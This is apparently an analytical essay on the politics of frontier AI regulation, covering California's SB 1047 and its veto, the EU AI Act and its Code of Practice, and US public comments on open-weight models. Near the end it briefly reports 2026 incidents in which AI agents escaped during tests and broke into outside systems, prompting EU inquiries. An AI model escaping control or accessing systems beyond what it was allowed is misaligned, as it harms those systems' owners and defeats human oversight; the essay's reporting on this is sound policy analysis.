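Supporters of open-weight models objected instead to the early bill's requirement for a "full shutdown" capability. CalChamber argued that developers who had to build one into their models could not give those models away. The June amendments limited the requirement to models and copies that the developer controlled. If the imaginary company Tern had published its model, it would not have needed a way to switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

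Tern would still have had to consider what other people might do to those copies. Under the June text, responsibility passed to the person modifying a model only if that person used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the 10^26 that made a model subject to the law. The committee's staff doubted that the original developer could vouch for a model after that much further training. They cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or about one token for every 65 million in the original data.

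The committee kept the figure of 3 × 10^25 and allowed the Frontier Model Division to revise it starting in 2027. So open-weight developers had won the argument about shutdown but not the one about responsibility, which probably mattered more to them.

### Who registered a position

The committee lists record a large increase in organised opposition between spring and summer.

| Registered position | Senate Judiciary Committee, April | Assembly privacy committee, June |
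|---|---|---|
| Support, including sponsors | 41 | 39 |
| Support if amended | 0 | 2 |
| Oppose unless amended | 0 | 2 |
| Oppose | 9 | 19 |

Most supporters were AI safety groups and small technology companies. By June they also included the Latino Community Foundation and SEIU California, the state council of a large union of service and public-sector workers. The opponents were mainly trade associations. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association represent technology companies, but others represent land-title insurers and petrol stations. A small start-up and a union each count once in these totals, so they are a poor measure of public support.

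OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic did not appear on either list. Large companies can lobby through their trade associations or directly. Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

The June list did not include the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA or any women's organisation. Groups missing from the list were not necessarily neutral all year. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign the bill in September, after the last committee had finished with it.

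Organisations concerned with present harms were divided. A service workers' union and a Latino charity supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, registered their positions as "support if amended".

### Support for a different bill

EFF's label was misleading. In a letter of 26 March to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, EFF (2024) asked legislators to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. That would have meant dropping or sharply reducing the safety rules that gave the bill its name. EFF was missing from the April list, although its letter was dated a week before the hearing.

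EFF argued, like the scholars of near-term harms, that a focus on distant catastrophes "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". It also thought that vague rules would favour the richest companies, which could afford to work out what the rules meant. It objected to criminal penalties for developers who guessed wrongly about the future. As a privacy organisation, it disliked a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and that they keep records on those customers for seven years.

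The Californian session is a rough test of the argument about attention. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) counted more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Legislators might have passed more such bills without SB 1047, but its progress did not stop them from working on present harms.

EFF took one of its arguments directly from academics. Its letter quoted at length from *AI safety is not a model property*, which Narayanan and Kapoor had published earlier that month. The quotation included their example of phishing emails, and a footnote gave the source.

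The example fitted SB 1047 loosely. An ordinary phishing email would not have counted as a disaster under the bill, though it might have been the first step in an attack on a power station. Legislators later narrowed the clause on cyberattacks to cases where a model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it, which would have excluded most help with writing a plausible email.

EFF liked CalCompute because it would weaken large companies' hold on computing power. The Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners have included Google, Amazon and Apple, also praised it but opposed the rest of the bill. CalCompute offered public money for computing without imposing duties on model developers, which made it easy for both groups to support.

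### The August amendments

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, and the largest rewrite came in the Assembly on 15 August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes and the concern behind most of them. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and had an interest in making the bill sound reasonable, but his account of the changes matches the bill's text.

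| Before | After | Concern it answered |
|---|---|---|
| The state could seek fines before any harm occurred | Fines for developers required harm or an imminent threat | Premature enforcement |
| Developers gave "reasonable assurance" of safety | Developers took "reasonable care" | Nobody can foresee every harm |
| A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Too much bureaucracy |
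| Certificates under penalty of perjury | Statements to the attorney general | New criminal liability |
| Developers specified tests before training | Developers recorded tests before release | Testing changes as it goes along |
| Anyone using 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became its developer | The fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million | Burdens on open-source developers |
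| Developers and cloud companies published uniform prices | Legislators removed the rule | Unintended effects on start-ups and larger companies |

The change from assurance to care was substantive. If a model causes a disaster, a company that promised safety has failed, but one that promised care may have a defence if it tested the model properly and the disaster was hard to foresee.

The enforcement clause still mattered because of the fines it allowed. By Heim and Koessler's estimate of 2024 prices, the computing power for Tern's training run would have cost about $210 million. Tern could have been fined up to $21 million for a first violation that harmed someone and up to $63 million for a later one, in addition to any damages. It would not have faced those fines for a violation that neither harmed nor endangered anyone.

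Some amendments weakened the bill, but others made it stricter. Developers would now have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some parts blacked out, as well as send them to the attorney general. Auditors who knowingly lied could be fined.

Economic Security California Action lost the most of the bill's sponsors, since the pricing rule addressed its complaint about Amazon, Google and Microsoft more directly than any other part of the bill. It still asked Newsom to sign. After the final vote, its director, Teri Olle, said it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power", according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

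The rewrite changed Anthropic's position. In July the company had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credited it with the August changes. Fortune (2024) reported that Amodei then told Newsom the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he still worried about broad enforcement and heavy reporting duties. Calvin credited discussions with companies, academics and open-source developers more generally, so the changes should not all be attributed to Anthropic.

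The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, while FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour. Assembly members can add or change votes after the roll call if the result stays the same, which may explain the difference. Wiener's office reported nine Senate votes against the bill. Only one senator had voted against it in May, when it was stricter in most respects.

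### Letters from companies and universities

Other companies raised objections that Wiener could not resolve by softening the bill. OpenAI wrote to him on 21 August, after the rewrite, that the federal government should handle the security risks of frontier models and that a state law could slow innovation and drive talented people out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so moving out of the state would not exempt it.

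Meta worried about being liable for what other people did with its open models. It also complained that the bill relied on safety standards that nobody had written yet. Andreessen Horowitz called the thresholds arbitrary and said they would burden start-ups, although a start-up would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model.

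Researchers and students at the University of California shared Meta's concern about open models, but for a different reason. They could not afford to train large models and relied on companies to release them, so academics would have fewer models to study if the bill made companies more cautious. They also doubted that anyone could forecast a model's dangers scientifically. The first objection applies even if the bill's supporters were right about the risks, while the second depends on how good the tests are.

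Anthropic objected to how the law would work, and changes to the text won the company over. OpenAI, Meta and the university researchers were worried about who should regulate, or about whether developers should be responsible for copies of their models outside their control. The August amendments did little to address those objections.

Business groups used the academics' arguments. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) quoted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who warned that the bill would deprive students of models and data when they were already at a disadvantage to Big Tech. Li had also co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. In April, Senate staff had quoted Li in support of the bill, using her remark that public-sector research was falling behind industry to explain why California needed CalCompute. Her two statements are consistent, since a person can want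 the state to buy computers for universities without wanting it to regulate the models.

### Footnotes in a congressional letter

Scholarship on near-term harms appeared most clearly in letters by Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In the first, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she told Wiener that she rarely commented on state legislation and had not expected his bill to move so quickly. On 15 August Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and six other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas.

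They welcomed the new amendments, but still opposed the bill's basic design. Their footnotes included several scholars from the near-term side of the debate:

- Emily Bender had testified to the House science committee in October 2023. Lofgren and Eshoo said that testimony at that hearing "directly contradicted" many assumptions behind the bill, and referred readers to hers.
- Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had written a 2020 workshop paper urging safety researchers to learn from failures of systems already in use. The letter cited it as evidence that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions.
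- Mozilla had published a joint statement on safety and openness in October 2023. Lofgren and Eshoo used it to argue that openness makes AI safer.

All of these works predate SB 1047. Bender testified four months before Wiener introduced the bill, so she could not have been discussing it, and a footnote citing her testimony does not show that she opposed it. Lofgren and Eshoo applied her testimony to a new question, which she might have answered differently.

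They also cited a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues as having "debunked" a report of sudden new abilities in large language models. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many such jumps come from scoring methods that give no credit for nearly correct answers. If they are right, abilities grow more predictably as models get larger, which, if anything, suggests that a compute threshold could work.

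The rest of the letter was closer to the trade associations' arguments. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that the bill would hurt innovation, endanger America's lead over China and regulate a subject better left to Congress. They thought controls on laboratory equipment would do more to prevent biological attacks, and pointed out that Californians could download a model published in another state. They also criticised the bill for dealing with "speculative misuse" when scams and nonconsensual pornography were already hurting people.

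Wiener's side often said that the bill would affect only a few large companies. Lofgren and Eshoo replied that this was dangerous, because a regulator with only a few companies to oversee could be captured by them. They wanted small firms to have a safe way of complying with the same requirements. But that would have extended the law to the companies that Andreessen Horowitz said it was protecting.

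Local business groups quickly repeated Lofgren's objections. On 9 August, two days after her first letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised her by name and complained that the bill stressed hypothetical risks while neglecting misinformation and other present problems. The chamber had no obvious record of campaigning on those problems, and it issued the statement to stop SB 1047. The argument may still be right, but the chamber's use of it is poor evidence that concern about present problems was spreading.

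Supporters borrowed in the same way. In their analyses, the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly privacy committee both quoted the AI principles of TechEquity, a group concerned with technology's effects on housing and work, to explain why the state needed to regulate AI. TechEquity is not on either list of the bill's supporters.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom made three main criticisms. He wrote that the bill could give people a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

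| Argument against the bill | Who had made it | Newsom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Small models can be dangerous too | CalChamber's coalition | Agreed |
| Rules should depend on how people use AI | CalChamber's coalition | Agreed |
| The evidence cannot yet support such strict rules | Lofgren and Eshoo | Agreed, but would not wait for a catastrophe |
| Congress should act instead of California | CalChamber's coalition, Lofgren and Eshoo, OpenAI | Disagreed |
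| The bill would discourage open models | Lofgren and Eshoo, Meta, university researchers | Did not mention it |
| The bill would entrench large companies | EFF, Chamber of Progress, Lofgren and Eshoo | Did not mention it |

The criticism about small models was partly sound. From 2027, a state agency could have lowered the bill's threshold for the number of operations used in training, but only the legislature could have changed the condition that a model cost more than $100 million to train. But this is a reason to regulate more models, and the veto left the large ones without these rules too. Newsom also wrote that regulation must adapt to new technology, without mentioning that the bill required the agency to update the threshold every year.

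His complaint about basic functions needs a similar qualification. The bill would have covered a model that helped people write recipes if the model was large enough. But the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a disaster because the same model might also be able to help someone attack a water system.

Parts of the message resemble arguments that opponents had made for months. CalChamber's coalition argued in April that the bill wrongly equated size with risk, and by June it was complaining that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. Lofgren's wording is an even closer match. In CalChamber's account of her first letter, she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute.

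Two people are very unlikely to have come up with that phrase separately. Most likely, somebody in Newsom's office had read her letter or a summary of it, or both offices had taken the phrase from the same source. This is evidence that his office had encountered her arguments, but it doesn't show whether they changed his mind. A governor who had already decided on a veto would also have looked through the opponents' letters for good reasons to give.

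Newsom may have had other motives. Early in the veto message, he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and those companies pay taxes and employ his voters. He also rejected Lofgren's most insistent argument, that the issue should be left to Congress. House Science Committee Democrats quoted her repeating it when she welcomed the veto. Emails between the governor's staff and lobbyists, or drafts of the message, would be much better evidence of influence than shared phrases.

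Newsom's later decisions give some evidence of how much he cared about high-risk uses. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He had criticized SB 1047 for overlooking critical decisions of this kind. He objected that SB 7 was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. He had signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, two weeks before that veto.

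## Did the same objections appear in the European Union?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. A program that ranked job applicants was "high-risk", so its maker would have to test and document it, while the maker of a spam filter would have almost no duties. A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the draft effectively exempted the companies that built such models, because the duties would fall on whoever adapted one for a high-risk use.

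Europe therefore started with the kind of law that IBM asked the US Senate for, one that regulates uses of AI but not models. Much of the later argument was about whether to add rules for models.

### Scholars who wanted rules for models

Gebru and her colleagues published their brief in April 2023, a few weeks after Gebru helped write the reply to the pause letter. Her co-authors included West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, as well as staff of Mozilla and Hugging Face. The institute counted more than 50 other signatories. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, backed the brief and said developers must not "shuffle off the responsibility" for how people use their systems.

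The brief argued that some harms are present in a model before anyone uses it. A model may have memorised phone numbers and medical documents, or may produce hateful text about minorities. A business that rents the model cannot inspect or change the training data. If the law covered only uses, a large developer could profit from every application of its model without being legally responsible for any of them.

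The brief also attacked an exemption that the member states' governments had added in 2022. Unless a developer had good reason to expect misuse, it could escape its duties by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the model for anything high-risk. Gebru and colleagues compared this to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that safety is mostly not a property of models. Their argument conflicts with the brief less than it seems to, because they were concerned mainly with misuse, whereas a model that recites someone's medical records is faulty whatever the user intends.

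Campaigners on catastrophic risk also wanted rules on AI models. In the same month as the brief, 12 members of the European Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, as SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported. That July the Future of Life Institute (2023) urged legislators to keep the definition broad and not write a law about ChatGPT. Gebru and colleagues had given the same warning, but they mentioned statistical models that allocate welfare benefits, while the institute was worried about systems that might create dangerous chemicals or make long-term plans.

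The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act in June 2023. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, it would have required developers, among other things, to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and limit the environmental damage from their data centres. It had no compute threshold, so these duties would have applied to small developers as well as to OpenAI.

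### Three governments and a 22-person company

Parliament, the member states and the Commission usually settle the final version of an EU law in private talks. By autumn 2023 the AI Act's negotiators were moving towards a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models. In November, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Germany, France and Italy turned against the scheme under pressure from domestic AI companies.

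Germany, France and Italy argued in a joint paper that the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the applications (summarised in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow a code of conduct and publish a technical sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. Euractiv (2023), which had seen the paper, reported that there would be no sanctions at first. AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping the rules on AI models would be a historic failure.

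Two start-ups did much of the lobbying. The French company Mistral had 22 employees, and one of its main assets was the lobbyist Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. As minister, he had said Europe needed more regulation, but he later helped organise a letter in which 150 companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. In Germany, representatives of Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in six months. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications but not models.

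These details come from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and concluded that the companies had "captured" the process. The meetings alone do not prove that, since the French and German governments had their own reasons to want a national AI champion. But some of the companies' remarks support the accusation. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, said he had made a suggestion one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next.

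Mistral presented itself as Europe's alternative to American technology companies, but it was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, as MLex revealed in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who heard from people involved that the big American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

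American critics of licensing usually fear that large companies will capture regulation by asking for more of it. In Brussels, critics accused companies of capture for seeking fewer rules, an effort led by small companies.

### The threshold as a compromise

Negotiators settled the matter during about 36 hours of talks in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have some transparency duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Developers would have further duties if their model posed "systemic risk", which the law would presume if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

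Parliament had wanted duties for all such models and the three governments had wanted none with penalties attached, so a line between large and small models was a compromise. This may partly explain Hooker's complaint that no government had justified its number. The compromise also disappointed people who wanted more regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that most of Parliament's binding duties, including checks on fundamental rights, had disappeared, and that GPT-4 was the only model above the line at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

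The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The imaginary company Tern would have two weeks to notify the Commission once it knew its model would cross the threshold. Tern could argue that the model was not dangerous enough to count. The Commission could also designate a smaller model if it was dangerous enough.

Tern could be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules. Its revenue has averaged $30 million a year, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, more than half its average annual revenue. A company with sales of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion, but that is only 3 per cent of its sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but the maximum is harsher for a small developer.

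### Which risks the Code of Practice covers

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not specify exactly which ones. Its definition includes damage to public health and safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that was meant to supply the details. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups joined the process, which began on 30 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*.

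Under early drafts, developers of the biggest models had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this assessment optional. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process that month because the draft did not protect people's access to reliable information. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected to the draft's treatment of discrimination. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the draft rewrote a law they had already agreed on.

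The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, went part of the way back:

| Risk | What a company that signs the safety chapter must do |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Always assess it |
| Loss of control over a model | Always assess it |
| Cyberattacks | Always assess it |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Always assess it |
| Others, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democracy | Consider whether the model poses such a risk on a systemic scale, and assess it if so |

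The last row is no longer purely optional, but the company is the first to judge whether discrimination by its own model is systemic, and it has no such discretion over biological weapons. The objectors were therefore right that the Code treats rights as less important than catastrophes, although the Act itself does not.

Campaigners blamed lobbying for the weaknesses. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl that found Big Tech "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the process. Companies that built models had their own workshops with the people drafting the Code.

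Meta refused to sign any of the Code, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter, which involves assessing risks such as whether a model might help someone make a weapon, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way.

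The closest thing to an accelerationist attack came from US Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. European companies talked much more about competitiveness and national independence than about cures that regulation might delay.

### Pausing the law

A week before the Commission published the Code, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses, but the Commission refused.

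That November it proposed to delay some of the rules after all, as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, had already joined more than 100 other organisations in calling the package the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. Much of their anger was about data protection. The AI part became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

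| Rules | Original start | Start after the package |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the package left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The delay therefore applied to the rules that scholars of present-day discrimination had most reason to want, while the rules on systemic risk went ahead. Attention to catastrophes probably did not cause this, although it looks like the outcome those scholars had feared. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet appointed their regulators, and industry had lobbied for more time.

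The delay is also awkward for anyone who said in 2023 that Europe should regulate uses instead of models. Mistral's chief executive had publicly made that argument, and less than two years later he signed the letter asking to postpone the rules on uses. A company can sincerely prefer rules on uses and still think they are badly prepared. But the companies that had argued for regulating uses did not support those rules when the deadline approached.

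The package also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or of children. General tools are exempt if their makers have taken reasonable measures to prevent such images. The package let more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias. For general-purpose models, the main changes were administrative. The Commission lost the power to give codes of practice formal legal approval, and its AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising most products that a developer builds on its own model. The office would supervise a chatbot that Tern built on its own model, but national regulators would usually still supervise a hiring tool that another company built on the same model.

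### Harms groups in Brussels and Sacramento

None of the European harms groups described here sided with industry against the model rules. Gebru and colleagues asked for such rules before Parliament voted, and AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory supported the rules. In July 2023, EDRi and about 150 other organisations also asked for clear duties on the providers of general-purpose AI, so that those duties would not fall on smaller companies instead.

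In California, by contrast, EFF asked legislators to turn SB 1047 into a bill about public computing, and neither AI Now nor DAIR registered a position in the committee lists. AI Now and DAIR are both American and had helped to lead the European campaign, so nationality does not explain the difference.

The content of the two laws explains the difference better. Parliament's model rules dealt with bias, privacy and energy, while SB 1047 dealt only with disasters. Europeans also didn't have to choose between regulating models and regulating hiring software, since one law was supposed to do both. When the Code's drafters narrowed the model rules to a few catastrophic risks, European groups began to complain about priorities much as EFF had. They wanted discrimination added to the list, but did not ask for biological weapons to be removed.

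This comparison is limited because some European groups that disliked the model rules may have said nothing. The December 2023 talks also took place behind closed doors, with no equivalent of California's lists of supporters and opponents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how outside experts take part, and how a company can answer the case against it.

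The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Companies whose models posed systemic risk got extra questions. Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions also covered copyright, so the AI Office did not confine the first use of its powers to catastrophic risk.

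The incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems soon dominated the work. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later the Commission's panel of 60 independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control. The panel's members include Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The groups that care most about present harms are represented on a separate advisory forum, which in November elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs.

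The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also reports that three AI safety organisations called in an open letter for every available measure, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own accounts of themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these. That would require staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported earlier in the year that few of the office's staff worked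 on AI safety.

Leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, instead asked for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

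It is uncertain whether the Act covers what happened. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a company for selling a model without adequate tests, but not for losing control of one while testing it.

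## What do public comments to US agencies show?

US agencies usually publish the comments they receive, so anyone can compare how a civil liberties group, a venture capital firm and a software company answered the same question. The talks that settled the EU's AI Act, by contrast, took place in private.

Three dockets are especially relevant to large AI models. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office that advises the president, asked for comments on open-weight models. That September another part of the department proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report to it regularly. In February 2025 the White House asked what to put in its AI Action Plan. Only the September docket contained a draft regulation. The other two were requests for ideas, which officials were free to ignore.

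### Open-weight models

In an executive order, President Biden told NTIA to report on the risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights, or trained parameters. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gave the public about a month to respond to nine main questions and 52 sub-questions.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments, including 241 from individuals, 30 from companies, 17 from nonprofits and nine from trade associations. These totals are a poor measure of how many people held each view. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has about 375 member companies according to its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment Regarding "Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence"* (2024), sent one comment, as did an anonymous person who gave only the profession "artist".

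The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, opposed broad restrictions in *NTIA’s Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), warning against regulation "based on speculative risks". CDT worried that a handful of companies with closed models would decide what knowledge and expression to allow. It also feared monoculture, the problem Narayanan and Kapoor had raised about licensing.

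CDT wanted more research into *marginal* risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models or the internet. If a model gives a would-be poisoner only the instructions a search engine would have found, its marginal risk is small. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked NTIA to use the same test.

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes emerging technologies as a route to prosperity, reached much the same conclusion about restrictions. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) wrote for the institute that they "fully agree" with a letter from CDT, Mozilla and nearly fifty other organisations and scholars about the benefits of open models, including the protection of civil rights. The two comments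 also cited the same survey, which found open-source code in 96 per cent of the software it examined, and the same Harvard study, which estimated that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open-source code.

That evidence is about ordinary open-source software. It shows that sharing code can be extremely valuable, but it does not measure the danger of publishing a model that could help someone make a weapon. CDT acknowledged that the history of open source does not guarantee similar results for open AI models. Chilson and Whitehair were more confident and wanted NTIA to start by assuming that the benefits are significant compared with any risks.

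Chilson and Whitehair also made a constitutional argument. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. A federal court in California held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, even though code is functional. Chilson and Whitehair reasoned that model weights also communicate information to a computer, so people have a protected interest in publishing them. A rule requiring developers to train a model to give answers the government prefers would face an even stricter test.

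If courts agreed, the government would struggle to require a licence to publish weights. But the encryption case never produced a final appeal ruling, and weights differ from source code because people don't write them by hand and can't read them as an argument. CDT also thought the First Amendment might limit what the government could do, but used this to argue for carefully designed rules.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, drew on the encryption dispute to argue that restrictions on open models would fail to deal with the risks and would slow innovation and reduce competition.

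Supporters of restrictions focused on later models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI will escape human control, accepted in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that existing systems probably could not cause a catastrophe. But it argued that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training or rule out hidden ones afterwards, and that a developer cannot take back released weights. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to get better at forecasting dangerous abilities and to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

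| Commenter | Risk it emphasised | Objection | What it wanted instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | A few companies controlling AI | Broad rules would rest on speculation | Research on marginal risk, better industry practices, narrow rules |
| Chilson and Whitehair | Misuse by particular people | The line between open and closed is arbitrary, and weights are speech | Enforcement after someone causes concrete harm |
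| Center for Data Innovation | Loss of US competitiveness | Restrictions would not work | Policy based on evidence, and defence of open models abroad |
| Center for AI Policy | Dangerous future models | Release of high-risk weights | Forecasting, and limits on high-risk releases |

Once NTIA had decided not to restrict open models, CDT expected the government to help define safe practice. Chilson and Whitehair of the Abundance Institute instead wanted it to wait and punish misuse, and to treat open and closed models alike.

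Other nonprofits were closer to the middle. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had asked NTIA to consider the advantages and disadvantages of each degree of openness. New America's Open Technology Institute wanted government agencies to work together to support open models as a counterweight to dominant closed systems.

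In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it. The Open Technology Institute welcomed the report the same day in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

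Opponents of restrictions got the outcome they wanted for the time being, and the Center for AI Policy got some of the monitoring it had asked for. It is much harder to tell whether the comments made a difference. NTIA did compare open models with the alternatives, as CDT and Stanford had urged, but it had already asked for that comparison in its own questions. Aaronson and Moreno found that NTIA never explained how the comments had influenced its report.

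### A reporting rule for the largest models

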